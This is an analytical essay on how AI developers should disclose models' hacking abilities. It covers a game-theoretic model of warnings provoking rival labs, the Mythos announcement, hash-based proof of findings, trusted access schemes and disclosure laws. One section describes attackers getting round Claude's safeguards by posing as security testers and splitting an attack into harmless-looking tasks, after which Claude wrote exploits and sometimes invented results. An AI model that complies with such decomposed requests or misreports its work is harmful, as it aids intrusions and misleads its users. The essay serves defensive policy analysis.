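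B gains v_H by speeding up if A is advanced and a smaller amount, v_L, if it isn't. Speeding up costs B an amount c, plus a further h once the danger is confirmed, because B would suffer in the accident too. After a warning, it is therefore worth speeding up only if the chance that A is advanced is at least

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

Ding's example sets v_H at 10, v_L at 0, and c and h at 3 each, which makes u 0.6. It also assumes that 70% of the laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, a share that Ding calls q. If q were no higher than u, a warning would never make B speed up. When q is higher, B speeds up with probability b/b†, or always if b is larger than b†, where

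b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

With K_H at 3 and K_L at 1, b† is 6.6.

B reacts to warnings only some of the time. Suppose b is 4. If B never reacted, advanced laboratories would have nothing to fear and would warn as readily as the others. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would do better to speed up. If B always reacted, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that they would send only 44% of the warnings, and B would do better not to speed up. The balance is reached when B speeds up 4/6.6, or 60.6%, of the time, because exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories. At that rate, a laboratory for which warning costs 3 will warn if it isn't advanced and stay silent if it is.

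Real companies don't make such decisions by lottery, but Ding finds similar behaviour when A can't observe B's costs of speeding up and so knows only how likely B is to react.

### When a warning does more harm than good

In the example, the precautions that follow a public warning cut the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. When b is 4, the rival speeds up after 60.6% of warnings, so a warning lowers the risk by about 0.58 points on average (3 − 4 × 0.606). Only 4.2% of projects lead to a warning, so the overall risk falls by just 0.024 points from 3.6%. When b is 7, the rival always speeds up, and each warning raises the risk by 1 point.

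| Gain from warning (b) | Projects that lead to a public warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after one | Change in overall accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 0.8% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 4.9% | 8.3% | −0.159 |

A modest reward lowers the risk because laboratories issue warnings they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The risk is lowest when the reward, b, is 2.475. Above that, the rival's extra reactions do more harm than the extra warnings do good. Once b passes 4.2, the risk is higher than with no reward, and once b passes 4.95, it is higher than if nobody could warn at all. Someone who read only the warnings would struggle to notice the change, because every warning would still be true and, until b reaches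 6.6, exactly 60% would still come from advanced laboratories.

The confidential channel in the last row lets A tell some defenders without B finding out. Because it reaches fewer defenders, it cuts the risk by 2 points instead of 3, and A gains 0.25 less by using it. If B reacted to public warnings more than 8.3% of the time, an advanced laboratory's expected loss from that reaction would exceed 0.25 (3 × 0.083), so it would report privately. B would then infer that the laboratories still warning in public weren't advanced, and would stop reacting. B's reaction rate therefore settles at 8.3%. Both kinds of laboratory have less to lose by reporting, so they report more often, and the overall risk falls more than six times as much as it does without the channel.

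That large improvement depends on both channels giving the same outside reward, which makes up 3.25 of the 4 in this example. If the reward is publicity, a private report earns none of it. A would then gain only 0.5 from reporting privately, and under Ding's conditions no laboratory would use the private channel. So the result may apply to a government subsidy but probably doesn't apply to a company that warns partly to attract customers.

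### Warnings without a reward

Ding's most reassuring result is that voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk if nobody rewards the laboratory for giving them. The laboratory loses something by warning and would suffer in the accident, so its only reason to warn is to make the accident less likely. It would warn only if it expected the defenders' precautions to lower the risk by more than its rival would raise it.

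When b is only 0.75, the model has a second possible outcome, in which no laboratory issues a warning because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding gives technical reasons to think this outcome is unstable. If it did occur, though, a guarantee that unrewarded warnings are safe would be of little use, because no laboratory would issue any.

The guarantee also fits cyberattacks poorly, because it assumes one accident that hurts the laboratory along with everyone else. When criminals break into a hospital using another company's model, the hospital and its patients suffer nearly all the harm. A laboratory could therefore rationally issue a warning that protects its own customers, even if the race that follows endangers many more people elsewhere.

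Publicity is also an outside reward, and Anthropic got plenty of it in April. Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", in effect accusing Anthropic of having a large b. Even if he was wrong about the motive, the guarantee doesn't cover a company that gains customers by warning.

Ding's model includes only one rival developer. The argument for unrewarded warnings could still hold with several, as long as the laboratory adds up the danger from all of them, but the percentages would change. One rival's decision to speed up might also alarm another.

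The model also excludes direct reports of performance from warnings, so B has to guess how advanced A is. But Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside its warning, as Ding acknowledges. In the example, a rival certain that A was advanced would always speed up, because it would gain 4 by doing so (10 − 3 − 3). The scores may therefore have provoked competitors more than the warning did. They would have discouraged only a rival that thought Anthropic's lead was too large to close.

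### One week after Mythos

On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. The programmer Willison (2026) called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".

OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by training one of its existing models to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as preparation for more capable OpenAI models due over the following few months, and doesn't mention Mythos.

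OpenAI started its scheme for giving vetted defenders access to models with strong cyber abilities on 5 February, before the Mythos announcement. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many companies would soon offer such models, some of them open-weight. Willison admitted that he had missed the scheme's launch. In April, OpenAI added more access tiers and said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

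OpenAI issued its own warning in February, when Altman described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its risk scale, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview 19 days later. Anthropic almost certainly couldn't have trained such a model in that time, so a short gap between one company's warning and a rival's model doesn't prove that the warning prompted the model.

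The same goes for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about 16 days after the Mythos announcement. AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had made some of the largest jumps it had seen in attacks on simulated networks. The two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, which suggests that both were already close to it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a version for defenders on 7 May.

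Companies also make so many announcements that some will fall close together by chance. Between early February and early November, OpenAI made at least six other major announcements about cyber abilities. They fell in five of the 39 weeks, or about one week in eight. If three rivals each made announcements that often, independently of one another, at least one would make an announcement in about a third of weeks.

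OpenAI may still have reacted. A week is long enough to bring an announcement forward or expand a program, and news of Mythos had leaked in March. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Investigators would have to compare what OpenAI did with its earlier plans for computing power and releases. They would also have to distinguish a push for new abilities from wider access for defenders, which doesn't carry the same risk. GPT-5.4-Cyber looks mostly like wider access.

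OpenAI could also have reacted in April without outsiders noticing. If it had moved researchers onto exploit writing that month, outsiders might have seen the result only when Astra came out in September.

### "Cannot be held only by others"

The Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group also seemed to respond quickly. On 24 April, Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Bloomberg story about 360's AI agent for finding flaws, which the company said had found nearly 1,000 new ones. The story drew on a report by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who had reviewed 360's Chinese-language announcements. Some of them dated from earlier in the year, including one about tools for combining several flaws into complete attacks.

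360 had also used the system to help win the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Benincasa didn't think the system matched Mythos, and Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding one of the flaws that 360 claimed. But the company had been working on automated flaw-finding before 7 April. China's government had been backing contests in it for years, as Cary (2021) described in *Robot Hacking Games*.

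In June, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, came much closer than OpenAI to naming Mythos as a reason to push ahead with development. He presented a tool called Tulongfeng, which he said had found 3,432 flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Zhou said that a weapon as powerful as Mythos "cannot be held only by others". He conceded that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind American ones but said China could not wait for them to catch up. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* adds that he compared the situation to nuclear deterrence and warned that Americans could use Mythos to search Chinese systems while China remained blind.

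Zhou was selling a product and his company has government clients, so he had an incentive to make the threat sound urgent. The speech also doesn't establish why 360 began its work, but it is better evidence that Mythos helped him argue for continuing it.

He complained mainly that only the other side had the tool. He cited an American export ban on Fable 5, another Anthropic model, as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. Restricting a model keeps it from attackers, but it also gives those shut out a motive to build their own. An announcement that both warns about a model and restricts it, as the Mythos announcement did, may therefore provoke a foreign rival more than a warning or a restriction alone.

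If a Chinese developer built the same ability, Chinese state hackers might benefit without having to steal anything. Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report software flaws to government agencies before making them public. Benincasa thinks this lets the state turn improvements in finding flaws into attacks more directly than Western governments can.

### A rumour about mathematics

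OpenAI has described reacting to news of other people's progress, though in mathematics. On 1 September 2026, its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that these rumours and the strong performance of a new internal model inspired the company to try all the open ones. Its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move, about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them.

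The rumours, which were about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were exaggerated. The pair had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but not Navier–Stokes itself. A vague and partly false report that someone had succeeded was enough to set off a huge effort.

It isn't clear how much the rumours contributed. OpenAI had begun training the new model four days before it heard them and might have tried these problems anyway. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem. He alleges that news of the pair's work also led the company to focus on "forcing", a part of the problem that people often ignored. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, and that it had assigned agents to every version of the problem.

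Nobody had issued a safety warning in this case, and a proof about fluids endangers no one. In Ding's terms, h was zero, so OpenAI had less reason to hold back than it would after a warning about hacking. But OpenAI's speed is relevant to cybersecurity. It could act within days because it already had a capable model and only had to redirect it. A developer that hears of a rival's success with browser exploits could also redirect an existing model, long before it could train a new one.

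### Did the followers catch up faster?

If the Mythos announcement pushed rivals to hurry, similar models should have arrived sooner than people expected. According to SecurityWeek, Amodei had suggested that open-source and Chinese developers might match Mythos within six to twelve months. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 took about four months. In September, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos, with weak safeguards, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). The announcement may have sped up GLM-5.3's developers, or Amodei may have underestimated them.

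AISI's more systematic study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Some of that narrowing might be a reaction to Mythos, but developers had only about three months to react.

The gap doesn't seem to have narrowed much since. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was well behind the leaders, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5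 came out, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

This is some evidence against a large effect on the followers. It is much weaker evidence against a race in which everyone sped up, because the gap between leaders and followers stays the same if both speed up equally. Followers may also have wanted to go faster but lacked the computing power.

*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, took GPT-5.4-Cyber and 360's system as signs that the ability would probably spread and that nobody could contain it in a single model. Anthropic had made much the same assumption when it gave its partners early access so that they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available.

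If rivals would have built the same ability anyway, a warning mostly changes when they do. Suppose an open-weight equivalent would have taken five months to appear, and the warning cut that time by 10%. Attackers would then get the model about two weeks earlier, leaving defenders two weeks less to patch.

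## What should be published, when, and to whom?

A developer whose model is good at hacking can tell different people different things at different times. These are the main choices:

| Choice | What attackers get | What defenders can do with it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without methods | The news that it is possible | Plan budgets | Little, unless the test is public |
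| Full technical report | A method, sometimes an exploit | Copy the method, look for patches | Most of the claims |
| Proof now, details later | Almost nothing until the details come out | Maintainers can fix the flaw first | That the developer had the finding by a certain date |
| Trusted access | Only what leaks | Vetted defenders can find and fix flaws | Only what those defenders may reveal |
| Confidential warning | Only what leaks | Recipients can prepare | Nothing at first |
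| Misuse report | An outline of a method that worked | Look for similar attacks | Depends on the technical detail |

### Scores and full reports

A score alone gives attackers almost nothing they can use, but it goes out of date quickly. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 4 February 2026) listed 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce old flaws. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 83%.

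A developer can make a score more informative by explaining what it means in practice. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6's highest result was a single level 3 crash, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. These results show how big the change was without revealing to attackers which ten programs to look at. The programs came from a public collection, so other developers could run a similar test on their own models.

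Full reports let outsiders check much more. Because Anthropic had named the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, Fort, Semgrep and Vidoc Security could test whether other models found them too. Without those details, the argument about whether Mythos was special would have been mostly guesswork.

Exploit walkthroughs are the riskiest part of a full report and add the least to it. Mythos Preview built its Linux exploits from only a CVE number and a reference to the patch. Attackers with a comparable model therefore don't need a walkthrough, though attackers with a weaker one might. A developer can reasonably name a patched flaw at once, say that a working exploit exists, and hold back the walkthrough until most people have installed the patch.

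### Proving a finding without revealing it

A developer can also prove that it has found a flaw while keeping the details secret. On 2 November, Anthropic had 7,349 hashes on a public ledger, one for each finding. Anthropic explains how the system works:

1. Anthropic writes a file that describes the flaw, where it is, how to reproduce it and how severe it seems. The file has a strict format, with its fields in alphabetical order and no spare spaces, so the same information always produces exactly the same file.
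2. Anthropic runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public mathematical function that turns any file into a string of 128 characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string.
3. Anthropic publishes the string, which is the hash, with a date.
4. Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. The ledger then shows how severe the flaw is, but still doesn't name the software.
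5. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and see whether the result matches the hash.

Attackers can't recover the file from its hash. Because nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash, Anthropic also can't swap in a different flaw later.

The file also has to be hard to guess. If it contained only the words "flaw in Firefox", an attacker could hash the same phrase with each name on a list of products and look for a match. Anthropic's files contain long technical descriptions, and an attacker would have to reproduce the wording exactly.

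The dates on the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public. If a flaw became public on 10 June and Anthropic posted a hash on 20 June but dated it 1 June, that wouldn't prove Anthropic found the flaw first. To check when a hash was posted, outsiders need their own dated copy of the ledger, such as one from a web archive.

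A dishonest company could post hashes of a thousand guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even for a finding it has withdrawn, so people can at least count the hashes whose findings it hasn't revealed. A hash also can't show that an AI system found the flaw, or that the flaw matters.

The April post about Mythos included hashes for flaws that Anthropic did not name, such as the one in software that runs virtual machines. Anthropic has since listed a flaw in Firecracker, one such program, that fits the description. It may be the same flaw, and anyone can check once Anthropic publishes the file behind the April hash.

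Publishing only a hash of a report hardly hinders defenders, because maintainers still get the full report privately. More developers should publish hashes, and they could do it for test results as well as flaws. For example, a developer could publish a hash of the logs from a test in which its model broke out of an unnamed browser, then release the logs after the browser's maker had fixed the problem.

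### Trusted access before general release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give vetted defenders stronger cyber functions than they give the public. This is a form of differential access, the idea that developers should help defenders get AI tools and keep them from attackers. Its supporters argue that denying everyone access doesn't hold attackers back for long, since they can use open-weight models, steal a model or build one. Defenders who obeyed the restrictions, they say, would then have no experience with the tools their attackers were using.

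Under this approach, a developer promotes low-risk models to as many defenders as possible, checks who is using medium-risk ones, and gives the most dangerous ones to only a few defenders. The developer also considers how many people depend on an applicant's security and whether the applicant can use the model safely. A whole town may depend on a small water company that has nobody who can run such a model. Supporters suggest a service for such organisations in which the model's operator attacks their networks on request and reports the weaknesses, so they never have to handle the model.

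In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages until November, but two recent graduates had already published their own replica in August. The delay gave researchers time to study misuse, but no patch could protect readers from false news. The months Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos were probably more valuable, because its partners could use them to fix software flaws.

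The main weakness of differential access is that attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities. A defender may write an exploit to convince a maintainer that a flaw is serious, and an attacker could use the same code to break in.

Developers have tried various ways to separate defensive from offensive uses. When Google launched its latest security model in September, two Google managers said the company had prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them, according to The Hacker News. Google was then working with more than 650 partners. Prioritizing fixes helps somewhat, but a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to an attacker.

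Anthropic let users of its Fable 5.1 model look for flaws, but said it expected to redirect some other requests, including those to write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws, to its Opus models. The restriction on compiled programs makes some sense, because software makers have their own source code and attackers often don't. But malware analysts usually have only the compiled program, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to help vetted defenders with this kind of work.

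When attackers' and defenders' requests look the same, developers have to judge the person making the request. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. A check that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly rejects 10% of defenders would let in five attackers and turn away 990 defenders. Many of those 990 would probably be volunteers and independent researchers, who can't name a well-known employer.

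Developers have been widening access anyway. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its security product, set up a $35 million fund for open-source security and planned to expand its scheme for verifying security professionals, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Trusted access can also keep useful findings from other defenders. Anthropic's original partners in Project Glasswing had confidentiality agreements, which they had requested. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic later relaxed these agreements so that partners could share important findings more widely. Such agreements make sense while a flaw has no patch, but once it is patched, they mostly keep other defenders from learning about it.

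Zhuo and colleagues argue that restrictions on access fail once a model leaks or somebody else builds a similar one. They want defenders to deliberately build AI that can attack, confine it to practice networks that record everything it does, and use what they learn to train AI that only defends. They may be right that restrictions don't last, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos after about four months, but software makers can release a lot of patches in that time. The defensive AI in their plan may also be able to carry out attacks, because it has to understand them well enough to stop them.

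### Confidential warnings

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a way for developers to warn the government about a dangerous ability before the public hears of it. Anyone who discovered such an ability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to groups of agencies responsible for particular risks, and to companies that could help. The aim is to give these defenders as much warning as possible.

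The proposal borrows from coordinated disclosure of software flaws, but an agency that learns of a model's hacking ability can't remove it the way a maintainer can fix a flaw. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, the government and the developer use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before the model's release. Project Glasswing did something similar in 2026, except that Anthropic chose who got access to its model, Mythos. A public coordinator might have chosen differently. In April, a Discord group reportedly got access to Mythos before CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence.

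The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. A company that isn't sure what counts may report everything to avoid blame, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or report nothing because it doubts that the law will protect it. In the US, a 2023 executive order required some reports about powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

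Confidential warnings have two other problems. The government that receives them may also employ hackers, as in China, where the law requires companies to tell the state about flaws before they tell the public. And the recipients may do nothing, like the vendors who left flaws unfixed for years while CERT kept them secret.

A deadline would help with the second problem, as the 90-day limit did for software flaws. The developer could privately warn the government and the affected maintainers, and on the same day publish a hash of a copy of the warning with any dangerous details removed. It could release that copy a few months later, and everyone could then see what the government had known and when. This would preserve most of the benefit of a confidential channel, which in Ding's model lowered the risk of an accident by making rivals less likely to speed up.

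### The November 2025 espionage report

Reports of real misuse raise the same questions about detail. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

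Claude then used ordinary open-source hacking tools to scan networks, write exploits, try stolen passwords and sort through stolen data. People approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The attackers had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes invented results or reported passwords that didn't work.

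Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the software that the attackers built to direct Claude. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building it was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The article also reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of successful break-ins.

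Security specialists complained that Anthropic had left indicators of compromise out of its report. These are traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own records. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for going public but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. According to the security blog mbgsec (2025), Anthropic had given capable hackers a blueprint while giving defenders no hard data.

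Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. These probably included many of the best-defended organisations, but a small supplier that the same group had attacked was unlikely to have such an agreement.

Publishing the indicators would probably have done little harm. Anthropic had already banned the accounts, so the attackers knew somebody had noticed them. The benefit might have been modest too, since attackers can change their network addresses, and Beaumont himself said defenders could already detect the techniques. But other organisations could have used the indicators to search their old records for signs of a break-in. Anthropic told the victims it knew about, but it could see only what the attackers did through Claude, so there may have been others.

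Prompts are a harder case, because a trick that worked on Claude might also work on another company's model. It would be safer to share such prompts privately with other developers until they have fixed the problem.

Anthropic's practice has changed since then. Its September 2026 misuse report lists indicators for several groups, including network addresses and Telegram group identifiers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the criticism prompted this. It has also published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Combining many cases shows defenders which behaviour is common without giving attackers a detailed account of any one operation.

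The original report had some use for defenders even without indicators. MITRE, a nonprofit, added the campaign to its widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Defenders can use such entries to check whether they would notice a similar attack.

### Should people stop publishing attack techniques?

Security researchers have long published new attack techniques so that others can learn from them. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads a team that attacks clients' systems to test them, argues that defenders used to get a head start because novices needed time and practice to use a technique they had read about. Now, he says, the published description can become training data for an AI model that helps a novice carry out the attack.

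Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups, and expects researchers to consider their audience before publishing. He is predicting this more than demanding it, though he sees advantages in it. Professional testers could use techniques for longer, and trusted defenders would hear about them sooner. But criminals who discover the same techniques independently could also use them for longer.

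There is some evidence that models learn from published attacks. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. But they also say Anthropic did not specifically train the model to hack, and that its ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Zhuo and colleagues similarly argue that removing exploits from training data wouldn't remove the ability, because a model can work out an attack from how the software behaves. So secrecy might keep a truly new technique from attackers for a while, but it probably wouldn't make models much worse at hacking in general.

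One argument for openness is that it lets more people help build defences. Fussell gives the example of Kerberoasting, a way to steal passwords in Windows networks. One person described the technique, another built a tool for it, and a third worked out how to detect it. A closed group might never include the third person. If research were kept private, newcomers would also have less to learn from, and companies that rely on public research to detect attacks would need private partners.

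Publishing a technique together with a way to detect or block it therefore still seems worthwhile in most cases. Publishing ready-made attack tools is harder to justify. Culp and Schneier agreed on this in 2001, and AI doesn't change the argument much, except that a model can now build some of those tools from a published description of the technique.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report, which can be a system card, when they release a new model. The law firm ZwillGen explains that large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, say whether outside evaluators took part, and publish a general plan for managing those risks.

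Developers may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only some cyberattacks. It concerns very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that only helps criminals write exploits might not be covered.

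In California, developers report serious incidents to the state instead of the public. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to get them.

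New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after the state agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's financial regulator will write and enforce detailed rules. New York may therefore end up requiring more than California, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says some provisions already differ markedly.

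The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it and have the most capable models promise to send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information.

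None of these rules requires a developer to publish an exploit or name an unpatched flaw. The EU's code comes closest to a confidential warning scheme, because officials see much more than the public does. California's law requires developers to publish more, but the public still has to trust the developers about what they remove.

### What outsiders cannot test

Secrecy makes it easier for a developer to exaggerate and harder for an honest one to prove its claims. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post very hostile to Anthropic, complained that the 244-page Mythos system card had no count of zero-days, no list of CVEs and no breakdown by severity. The complaint is partly unfair, because a list would have helped attackers while nearly all the flaws were unpatched, and Anthropic published more in its technical post the same day. But a breakdown by severity, without product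 names, would have helped attackers very little, and Anthropic's dashboard now includes one.

The severity ratings also show why outside checks matter. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. If the rest were similar, they wrote, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Outsiders could not check this at the time.

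By November, maintainers had rated some of the findings, and they considered far fewer of them high or critical severity than Claude did. The contractors had rated a different group of findings, and maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software. But Anthropic paid the contractors, who may also have seen Claude's ratings before choosing their own. The April estimate was probably too high.

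Claims about safeguards are even harder to check. The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra means little to someone who can't see the test requests. If OpenAI published them all, attackers could study the ones the model didn't refuse, and developers could train later models to refuse those particular requests without making the models safer in general.

An independent tester such as AISI could write its own requests to test a model's cyber safeguards, keep them secret and publish only the results, including bad ones. AISI's December test of OpenAI's models didn't test the safeguards, because AISI had switched them off.
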